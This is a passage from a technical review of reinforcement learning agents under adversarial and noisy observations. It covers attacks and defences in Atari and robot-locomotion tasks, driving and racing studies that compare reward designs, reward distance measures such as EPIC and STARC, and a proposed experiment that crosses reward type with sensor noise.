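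The Atari game Pong has an even simpler reward, of 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost. A standard DQN agent won every game 21–0. When an adversary changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the agent lost every game 0–21. An agent trained with a version of the penalty that keeps its preferred action ahead of the others won 21–0 with or without the attack. Convex relaxation also gave a proof that no permitted change could have altered any of this agent's actions in those games. In RoadRunner, a harder game, such proofs covered only 48% of actions, although the agent's score held up under the attacks tested.

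### Adversaries that learn

The adversaries in these tests relied on rules of thumb, such as causing the largest possible change in the action. A year later, four members of the same team replaced them with an adversary that learns, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP, so they used PPO to train a second network to output a false reading within the budget, and rewarded it with the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary did not need access to the agent's own network.

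The learned attack was much stronger than earlier ones. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, a standard PPO agent had a natural return of 7,117. The best earlier attack reduced it to 489, so the runner hardly moved. The learned attack reduced it to −660 by making the runner go backwards. Of these tasks, HalfCheetah has the reward function closest to pure speed, since it rewards forward speed, subtracts a small penalty for effort and has no bonus for staying upright.

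Some of this fragility comes from neural networks, whose output can change sharply with a tiny change in input. But a policy that doesn't use a neural network can also be fragile. In an example from the 2021 paper, an agent crosses a small grid using a table that lists one action for each cell. An adversary that shifts the observed position by a single cell can lead the agent into a trap again and again. Once the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a POMDP, so memory should help. A POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that reached the goal almost every time against that adversary.

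In larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained the agent and the adversary in turns, keeping one fixed while the other learned. They called this alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. Some agents also used a recurrent network as memory. For each method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The table again gives the natural return, then the lowest return under any of the attacks.

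| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
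| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory made little difference unless the agent also trained against an adversary. Combining memory, adversarial training and a smoothness penalty gave the best results under attack in every task. On Hopper, a heavier smoothness penalty alone did not match the combination, and at the highest weight tested, the return without an attack fell to 1,436.

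Here, agents trained with the older defence against a weak adversary kept much of their natural return. On HalfCheetah, for example, they scored 5,241 without an attack but only 447 under attack. Training under attack therefore does not always cause the collapse seen in the 2020 experiments. In both studies, though, training against weak attacks gave little or no protection from strong ones.

On HalfCheetah, protecting the policy with the smoothness penalty alone nearly halved its natural return. If each episode is either clean or attacked throughout, this policy has a higher average return than standard PPO only when at least 49% of episodes are attacked. For the policy in the last row, the break-even point is 15%. The speed reward is the same in every case, so a designer has to estimate how common attacks will be before deciding which policy is better.

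### Cheaper training and harder tests

Training a second agent roughly doubles the computation. WocaR-RL (2022) avoids this by training an extra critic to predict the return under attack. This takes no additional steps in the environment, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) uses neither a second agent nor an extra critic.

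The Advis method uses ordinary training runs to estimate the return under attack. For each action the agent took, it approximates the worst-case probability an adversary could give that action by falsifying the reading. This is the lowest possible probability if the action was better than average, and the highest if it was worse. Advis divides this probability by the action's original probability to get a weight, then multiplies the weights along a run to determine how much that run should count. If an adversary could cut the probability of each of five good actions from 0.5 to 0.4, each weight is 0.8 and the run counts 0.8⁵, or about a third, as much.

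Over 100 such actions, the weight would be about two in ten billion, which makes the estimate useless. Andam and colleagues therefore apply the method to short stretches of each run, cap extreme weights and gradually raise the perturbation budget. On simulated control tasks, they report better worst-case returns and more efficient training than earlier methods.

They also found that researchers can overestimate an agent's robustness by testing it against too few attackers. A learned attacker has its own training settings, such as its learning rate, and the settings that work best against one agent often work badly against another, so a small group of attackers may include none that was set up well. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 attackers per agent, and Andam and colleagues used 2,328. Any reported return under attack is an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a better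 attacker might lower it. On Ant, for example, standard PPO scored 268 points under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under the learned one.

Most studies give the adversary the same budget ε for every reading. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested a PPO policy on Hopper by adding a constant to one reading at a time. The policy's average return was 3,548 with unaltered readings and 3,584 with 0.4 added to the torso's angle. It fell to 415 with 0.4 added to the torso's rate of rotation, and to 2,169 with 0.2 added to the height. A single ε therefore allows both harmless and severely damaging errors, and it may not resemble the errors of any real sensor.

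Chen and colleagues propose that the designer instead specify how much an attack may reduce the return. Their method then calculates a separate range of error for each reading in each state, with wider ranges where errors matter less. The calculation relies on several approximations, and Chen and colleagues describe its control over the actual loss as moderate. The ranges describe what one trained policy can tolerate, so they help find its weak points but don't show which errors it will meet.

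### Attacks on a car paid for its speed

A recent driving study comes close to the question of a simple reward under attack. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a car to turn left across traffic in a simulator. At each step the car earned

v / v_max − c,

where v is its speed and c is 1 if it has a collision and 0 otherwise. It observed its own speed and heading and the positions and movements of the six nearest vehicles, and it controlled only its acceleration.

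In the state-adversarial model, the adversary tries to lower the agent's reward. If the agent is rewarded for speed, the adversary can succeed by making the car slow down, which may be harmless. Wei and colleagues instead rewarded their adversary only for causing collisions. It could falsify the readings in at most 5 of the episode's 30 steps, so it had to learn when to attack. At each of those steps, it picked a target acceleration, then searched for a small change in the readings that would make the car choose it.

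Their defence, CARRL, alternates between training the car and training the adversary. Half of each training batch comes from steps under attack, which would otherwise be too rare to learn from. Much like the smoothness penalty, a constraint limits how much the car's action probabilities may differ between true and false readings, but it applies only to steps under attack. The table compares CARRL with standard PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), and with a version of SAC that has a safety constraint.

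| Method | Success without attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed without attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 18% | 13% | 10% | 13.0 |
| SAC | 89% | 43% | 13% | 9% | 12.8 |
| SAC with safety constraint | 96% | 68% | 48% | 39% | 12.7 |
| CARRL | 100% | 96% | 96% | 61% | 11.0 |

PPO never crashed on accurate readings, but it crashed in more than 80% of episodes under the weakest attack. CARRL did far better with a reward based only on speed and collisions. But Wei and colleagues don't specify the other methods' rewards, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the reward and how much to the training. CARRL had also trained against the same kind of adversary that generated the attacks.

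CARRL drove about 15% more slowly, which Wei and colleagues describe as the tradeoff for caution. Driving more slowly may barely reduce its reward. If the episode ends when the car completes its turn, a slower car loses reward only through discounting, as with the route-completion reward, and discounting has little effect over 30 steps.

When the adversary could attack at every step, CARRL's caution led it to crash less often than a version trained on continuous attacks, but also to complete slightly fewer turns. More of its episodes must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor finishing.

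An attack can even do harm while raising the return. Yan and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, studied a simulated hybrid car whose reward is the negative of the fuel it burns, with a separate constraint that keeps the battery's charge within a permitted range. If an attacker makes the battery look fuller than it is, the controller may rely more on electric power, which saves fuel but drains the battery too far. Someone monitoring only the return would think the car was doing better. Yan and Sun call an attack "stealthy" if it does not lower the reward and "effective" if it increases violations of the constraint. Six of the seven training methods they tried solved the problem under perturbed readings, but all of them used the battery constraint as well as the reward.

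### Smoothness as a second objective

In the walking experiments, the reward stayed the same and the designer added a smoothness penalty to the training objective. The penalty could be a second objective. The designer chooses its weight κ, just as one chooses the weight of a lane-keeping term, and a higher weight can reduce speed. If only the penalty counted, the best policy would take the same action whatever the agent observes.

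Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, treat robustness as a separate objective and rank it below return. They define a policy's robustness regret as its return with accurate readings minus its return with noisy ones. A policy that ignores its readings has zero regret under any noise and any reward, but it may be useless. Their method therefore maximizes return first. Then, among policies within a set tolerance of the best return found, it searches for the one whose actions change least when the readings change. The designer chooses how much return to give up, which is easier to interpret than κ. The method converges if the underlying algorithm does, although it may only search near a local optimum.

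The experiments used a tolerance of about 1%. On a grid with lava, where the return is at most 1, uniform random noise reduced the return of standard PPO from 0.95 to 0.50. The return fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues, and from 0.93 to 0.92 with the lexicographic method. On a grid with moving obstacles, all three methods scored 0.91 without noise. With noise, standard PPO scored 0.23, the smoothness penalty 0.45 and the lexicographic method 0.77. None of these tests involved an adversary, and the lexicographic agents had an advantage because they were trained with the same kind of noise as in the tests.

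There is also a good case that smoothness is not an objective in the usual sense. A reward term scores something that happens, such as leaving the lane, while the smoothness penalty depends on what the policy would do with readings it never received. Because the training code feeds invented readings to the network, the penalty can distinguish between policies that no reward can distinguish during clean training, such as the pair in Abel and colleagues' counterexample.

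The penalty also serves the original reward, since Zhang and colleagues derived it from a bound on how much an attack can reduce that reward. PPO's clipping also changes what an agent learns, but hardly anyone would call it an objective. On Humanoid, the penalty even raised the agent's return when there was no attack.

One way to decide is to ask whether the designer would still want the penalty if they could calculate every policy's worst-case return exactly. A designer who cares about passengers' comfort might, because smooth reactions are part of the goal, but one who only wants speed under attack would drop the penalty and maximize the worst-case return directly. For the second designer, smoothness is a substitute for the goal, and sometimes a poor one. For example, a car heading for a post that it can pass on either side should steer left if it is slightly left of centre and right if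 it is slightly right. The penalty discourages this sudden switch, so near the centre the car may steer too weakly and hit the post.

Even this designer has to decide how much return with accurate readings to give up for a better return under attack, and which false readings to prepare for. The speed reward determines each policy's return in both conditions, but it doesn't settle either choice. The designer does that by setting κ, the budget or the lexicographic tolerance. In this limited sense, robustness to an adversary is a second objective even when the task has only one.

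It is less clear whether a simpler reward makes policies more robust. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that it does, because a more complex reward seems to increase a given policy's robustness regret. By complexity they mean how much the reward varies, for example between actions, rather than how many terms it has. At the extreme, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so noise can't lower it. But the idea can't hold for every kind of added term. Potential-based shaping can make a reward much more complicated, but it shifts a policy's return by the same amount with accurate and with noisy readings, so the regret does not change.

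## How studies compare reward designs under noise

Testing whether a simpler reward makes a policy more robust requires training agents on simple and complex rewards, then measuring how much each agent's performance drops as its observations get noisier. Studies of racing and driving usually either compare rewards under accurate observations or add noise while keeping one reward, but not both.

### Several rewards, little or no noise

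Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, compared six rewards for a simulated car one-tenth the size of a real one. A conventional path follower steered along a precalculated racing line, and a neural network corrected the steering to avoid obstacles. Every agent received 1 for finishing a lap and −1 for crashing. The baseline reward had nothing else, and each of the others added one of these at every step:

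- position: 0.5 times the fraction of the lap just covered
- velocity: 0.04 times the speed along a reference line, minus 0.004 times the distance from it
- action: −0.01 times the size of the steering angle.

The position and velocity rewards used either the centre line of the track or the racing line, which is the path with the least curvature.

| Added reward | Lap time, empty track (s) | Lap time, obstacles (s) | Laps completed, obstacles |
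|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Position, centre line | 8.5 | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Position, racing line | 9.6 | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Velocity, centre line | 9.5 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Velocity, racing line | 8.5 | 8.8 | 94.3% |
| Action | 9.8 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

The position reward with the centre line tied for the fastest time on the empty track but came fourth with obstacles, so the ranking depended on the test even without noise. The ranking also depends on how heavily crashes are weighed. With obstacles, the velocity reward was 0.6 seconds faster with the racing line than with the centre line, but its crash rate was 5.6 percentage points higher. If each crash counts as more than about 11 seconds of lost time, the centre line is better.

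Each agent drove 1,000 laps with obstacles, enough to measure its completion rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But the study doesn't report how many agents were trained on each reward, and a second training run on the same reward might have produced a better or worse agent.

Two years later the same team found that rewarding the car for following the racing line made it slightly slower but more reliable, whereas in 2021 the racing line had made it faster but less reliable. In *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023) trained a network to choose both speed and steering from laser distance readings. One reward was again for velocity along the centre line. The other was for closely matching the speed and steering of a conventional planner that follows the racing line. With a top speed of 6 metres per second,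 agents with the racing-line reward completed more than 75% of laps on all four tracks. The centre-line agents were slightly faster but completed less than 25% on three of the tracks. A likely reason for the difference between the studies is that the 2021 network corrected only the steering, while the 2023 network also had to learn when to brake, which the planner's speeds helped to teach.

The 2023 study also varied the top speed. On one track, centre-line agents completed every lap at 4 metres per second, half at 6 and none at 8. Racing-line agents completed 60% at 6 and 40% at 8, so their advantage grew from 10 to 40 percentage points. However, in the four-track experiment, their advantage on the same track at 6 metres per second was more than 50 points. Both experiments averaged results over five training runs. The laser readings had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 throughout,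 so the results don't show how more noise would affect performance.

*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025) compares three rewards for city driving in nine-second scenes with recorded traffic. The safety reward subtracts 1 for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light. The navigation reward also gives 0.2 for each step of progress and subtracts 0.6 for leaving the route. The behaviour reward adds terms for comfort and for driving at, but not above, the speed limit. The table gives averages over three training runs. Progress is relative to the human driver in the recording, who scores about 100.

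| Reward | Scenes without a failure | Progress | Comfort | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.7% ± 0.6 | 79 | 57 | 0.67 |
| Navigation | 97.3% ± 0.3 | 165 | 50 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour | 96.2% ± 0.3 | 200 | 35 | 0.83 |

The reward with a comfort term produced the least comfortable driving. Charraut and colleagues suggest that comfort was hard to learn and that the incentive to drive fast outweighed it. The printed formula may also mislead anyone repeating the experiment. Its speed term is 0.3 times the larger of 1 and the car's speed as a fraction of the limit, so a parked car earns the same speed reward as one driving at the limit. Using the smaller of the two values would fit the description better.

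V-Max tested the robustness of only its best reward-trained agent, by adding random errors to the car's path during the first second. These errors change the car's position rather than its observations. The share of scenes without a failure fell from 97.4% to 94.5% for this agent, and from 85% to 35% for an agent that imitated human drivers. The V-Max software can also add noise to the observations, so the tools for a fuller comparison already exist.

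Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, varied both the reward and the test traffic. They trained two identical networks with PPO for 100 billion steps, one with a simple reward and one with a complex reward, in traffic where the same policy drove every car. The simple reward covered reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward added terms for comfort, lane position, speed and reversing. They then tested both policies in familiar traffic and among cars that followed a standard set of rules.

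With the simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions in familiar traffic. Among the rule-following cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and more training did not steadily reduce it. The complex reward gave the same pattern with a larger gap. This is weak evidence that the simple reward generalized better, because the complex one also raised the fixed part of the collision penalty from 0.5 to 3. The extra terms may not have caused the larger gap. The experiment also changed the other drivers rather than the sensors, and both policies received exact positions.

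Rewards made a much larger difference in *ManeuverNet* (Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), which concerns a robot with four steered wheels. The robot can't turn on the spot, so it often has to drive away from a target before reaching it. The table gives the share of targets the robot reached to within 15 centimetres and its average distance from the target.

| Reward based on | Success | Average distance (m) |
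|---|---|---|
| Distance and direction, adapted from car parking | 2% | 0.19 |
| Distance and direction, exponential form | 4% | 0.53 |
| Success or failure only | 55% | 0.25 |
| Direction, with more weight near the target | 72% | 0.27 |
| The larger of the forward and sideways distances | 92% | 0.15 |
| Distance, with more weight on sideways error | 97% | 0.16 |
| The same, with extra weight when the target is mostly to the side | 97% | 0.16 |

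The three best rewards depend only on where the target is relative to the robot. The two worst add a term for direction, and one of them leaves the robot close to the target but unable to reach it. That reward looks almost as good as the best one when judged by average distance.

Deflesselle and colleagues trained one agent per reward and tested each on new targets. These tests show whether that agent generalizes, but not whether a second training run would have succeeded. Luck could explain the difference between 92% and 97%, but is unlikely to explain the one between 2% and 97%. They also ran the agent trained on the last reward on a real robot, which had to estimate its position from its own sensors. It worked well, but they did not test the other agents this way.

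### One reward, rising noise

In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to race in a realistic driving game. On each of three tracks, it set a faster lap than any of that track's more than 130,000 human players. The policy received a small camera image and 17 numbers, including the car's velocity, acceleration and recent steering. The agent earned reward for progress and penalties for leaving the track, touching walls and steering abruptly.

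The team then tested the agents on the Monza track with noise added to the 17 numbers. All the agents could still complete laps with 2% noise, and a third could with 4%. Above 6%, none could drive. Average lap times also rose, but the averages cover only completed laps, so they leave out the agents that noise affected most.

The agents tolerated more noise in the camera image. They consistently finished laps when 10% of the pixels, chosen at random, turned black at each step, but completed none at 20%. Blacking out the pixels that most influenced the policy did far more damage, although these made up at most 5% of the image. The percentage of noise is therefore a poor guide to the test's difficulty unless the study also specifies which readings the noise affects and how.

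A racing agent seems much less sensitive to noise. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward with seven weighted terms, covering speed, staying on the track, finishing laps and following a racing line. They also penalized sliding and excessive rotation through separate constraints. The table shows the effect of adding Gaussian noise to the trained agent's observations.

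| Noise in testing | Lap time (s) | Rate of excessive sideways sliding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.75 ± 3.12 | 5.22 |
| Moderate | 55.13 ± 2.85 | 4.40 |
| Strong | 57.16 ± 3.04 | 3.87 |

The car still completed its laps under strong noise, about 6% more slowly. But Leng and colleagues don't state how large "moderate" and "strong" noise are, so readers can't compare this agent's tolerance with the Gran Turismo agent's. They attribute the reduced sliding to the policy becoming more conservative when its readings are noisy. If so, it didn't learn this caution from noise, which appeared only in testing. But the car may slide less simply because it is slower.

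Here are the designs side by side.

| Study | Rewards compared | What changed in testing | Training runs per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues (2021) | 6 | Obstacles | Not stated |
| Evans and colleagues (2023) | 2 | Track; noise fixed | 5 |
| Charraut and colleagues | 3 | Starting path, best agent only | 3 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | 2 | Other drivers | 3 in the main benchmark |
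| Deflesselle and colleagues | 7 | Targets and required precision | 1 |
| Vasco and colleagues | 1 | Sensor and image noise | 5 |
| Leng and colleagues | 1 | Observation noise | 5 |

None of these studies trained agents on several rewards and tested them all at several levels of sensor noise. The closest experiments tested the effect of missing information, in tasks other than racing and driving. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's wall task, narrowing the agent's view hurt performance much more with the shortest-path potential than with the goal-only reward. In Song and colleagues' drone experiment, removing the viewing reward lowered the student's success rate but not the teacher's. Both results suggest that a reward's effect can depend on what the agent sees. But the first is based on three failed runs out of ten, and the student in the second copied a teacher instead of learning from the reward.

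### What can spoil a comparison

Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a common score, because their returns are in different units. In the 2023 racing study, the centre-line agents completed fewer laps than the racing-line agents but earned more reward per episode because their reward had a larger scale. Even identical policies can have different returns, since potential-based shaping shifts every return by a constant.

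Scoring every agent on the same measure can still favour one of the rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists the most common measures in driving research as success rate, collision rate, deviation from the lane and an overall driving score. Lane deviation favours an agent whose reward had a lane term, and a car can get a perfect collision rate by not moving. The benchmark of Distelzweig and colleagues gives zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane position. Among rule-following cars, the policy with the simple reward reached its goal in 80% of difficult scenes but scored only 48 out of 100. Most of the gap came from qualities that its reward did not include. Such a score is reasonable if the designer wants those qualities, but it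 doesn't measure how well the agent learned from its reward.

Unequal tuning can also decide the result. Evans and colleagues adjusted their 2021 reward weights by hand to get high completion rates. In *V-Max*, PPO avoided failures in 91% of scenes and soft actor-critic in 97%, but Charraut and colleagues say they concentrated on tuning soft actor-critic. A reward can likewise do worse because it was tuned less. In the CARLA experiments of Jaeger and colleagues, changing only the mini-batch size changed which of two rewards did better.

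Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the usual practice of adjusting a reward until agents perform well. They found that a reward can overfit to one algorithm, or to one choice of learning rate and discount factor, and do worse with others. Experts they observed designing rewards had the same problem. The experts also tended to judge each state and action separately, and some of their rewards favoured the wrong behaviour when summed over time. A reward could presumably overfit to accurate readings too. If a designer tunes the weight of a lane penalty on cars with perfect sensors, that weight may be wrong in fog.

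Some flaws in a reward function can be found without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks and found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined. One check is to calculate how much crash risk an agent would accept to maximize its reward. Suppose a completed trip is worth 200, an immediate crash −100 and staying parked 0. Driving then earns more on average than parking as long as fewer than two-thirds of trips end in a crash. Without the crash penalty, driving earns more unless every trip ends in a crash.

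Noise raises the risk of crashing, so the size of the crash penalty matters when comparing reward designs under noise. If a complex reward includes a larger crash penalty, agents trained with it may slow down more in noise for that reason alone. A study of whether extra reward terms help should therefore keep the crash penalty the same across designs or vary it separately.

The rule for ending an episode has a similar effect. The car that earns 2 per step loses a future return of 200 if a crash ends the episode, but only about 79 if the simulator puts it back on the track after 50 steps. An experiment that changes this rule together with the reward can't separate the two effects, which was also a problem in the arm-reaching comparison by Vasan and colleagues.

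Changing the observation and the reward together makes it hard to tell which change affected performance. When Leng and colleagues removed their agent's racing-line guidance, which consisted of three reward terms and an extra map layer showing the racing line, the agent's lap time rose from 54 to 115 seconds.

Testing only the best agents can hide the variation between training runs. Vasco and colleagues tested the top five agents from each run under noise, and Charraut and colleagues tested only their best policy. This is sensible for a team that wants to use its best agent, but it doesn't show how a typical agent trained on that reward would perform under noise. It may also favour fragile agents, because the policy that is fastest with accurate readings may leave the least room for error.

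When a study adds noise only during testing, the agent cannot learn caution from its reward, so a speed reward may look more fragile than it is.

### Distances between rewards

Researchers have also proposed ways to compare two rewards directly, without training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

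C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Adding a potential to R leaves C unchanged because every term containing the potential cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance.

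STARC (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) is a family of similar distances that also accounts for the environment's dynamics. Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. A small distance limits how much return an agent can lose under one reward by optimizing the other.

These distances can show whether a complicated reward is a simple one with shaping added. They don't measure robustness to noise, because they are calculated without the agent's observations or learning algorithm. A memoryless policy that acts on noisy readings behaves like a stochastic policy that acts on the true state, as in the "merged" policy of Sun and colleagues. Two rewards at zero distance therefore rank such policies in the same order at any fixed level of noise. If agents trained on those two rewards differ in robustness, the difference must come from learning,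 and the distance can't predict it.

When the EPIC distance between two rewards is not zero, noise can determine whether they favour different behaviour. The earlier car, which can drive at 10 or 6 metres per second with a discount factor of 0.5, is an example. One reward is for speed alone, and the other also subtracts 300 for a crash. With accurate readings the car never crashes, so both rewards favour driving fast. With noisy readings, the speed reward still favours driving fast, but the other favours driving slowly, by 11.4 to 7.8. The EPIC distance is the same in both cases because the rewards have not changed. A distance is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two rewards is better under noise.

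### Crossing reward and noise

A direct test would train some agents on each reward with noise and others without, then test all of them at several noise levels. For a car, the simple reward could measure only progress, while a shaped reward adds terms for lane position and smooth steering. Half of the agents on each reward would train on accurate readings, and half on readings with random position errors of 0.2 metres. Every agent would then drive with errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 metres.

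Everything else should stay the same, including the network, the amount of experience, the crash penalty and the rule for ending an episode. The training code should compute both rewards from the true state, so that noise affects only the policy's observations. Each combination of reward and training noise should get the same number of tuning trials, on tracks that are not part of the final test. Using the same learning settings for every agent might favor one reward over the other, although it would be simpler.

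The study could score all the reward designs by how far the car travels in 60 seconds, with a crash ending the attempt. This measure reflects both speed and crashes, but a designer who cares about comfort would need another one. The next table uses invented numbers to show what an interaction between reward and noise would look like.

| Reward | Training readings | No error (m) | 0.1 m error (m) | 0.2 m error (m) | Loss from noise (m) |
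|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Accurate | 1,200 | 900 | 500 | 700 |
| Shaped | Accurate | 1,100 | 1,000 | 750 | 350 |
| Progress | Noisy | 1,050 | 1,040 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Shaped | Noisy | 1,000 | 990 | 950 | 50 |

Researchers who compared the rewards only on accurate readings would have just the first two rows of the "no error" column, and would prefer the progress reward. If they added noise only in testing, they would conclude that shaping halves the loss. That is true of agents trained on accurate readings, but with noise in training, the loss is equally small under both rewards, and the progress reward is 50 metres ahead at every noise level. In this invented case, the designer should keep the simple progress reward and add noise to the training.

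A policy trained with noise can cover at least 1,000 metres with errors of 0.2 metres, so the readings still contain enough information to drive well. The fall to 500 metres in the first row therefore comes mostly from training without noise and could largely be avoided.

The experiment needs enough training runs to distinguish an interaction from chance. Suppose the loss from noise varies between runs with a standard deviation of 200 metres. With ten runs for each combination, the difference of 350 metres between the first two losses has a standard error of about 90 metres, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With three runs, the standard error is about 160 metres, and chance becomes a plausible explanation. Ten runs for each of the four combinations require 40 training runs in total. Testing at more noise levels takes little extra computation because it needs no further training.

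The study should also decide in advance whether to compare losses in metres or in percentages. If noise cuts one agent's distance from 1,000 to 500 metres and another's from 800 to 400, the first loses 100 metres more, but both lose half. The results then show an interaction in metres but not in percentages.

A single network might let researchers compare many more rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy that receives ten settings of its reward as part of its observation, and these settings change every training episode. Changing a setting after training changes how the car drives. Lowering the collision penalty from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9%, and removing the comfort penalty raised the number of comfort violations from 0.6 to 5.1 per episode. A researcher could train such a network with noisy readings and test many rewards at each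 noise level. But the network shares what it learns across all the rewards, so a reward might appear to work even if an agent trained on it alone could not learn from it.
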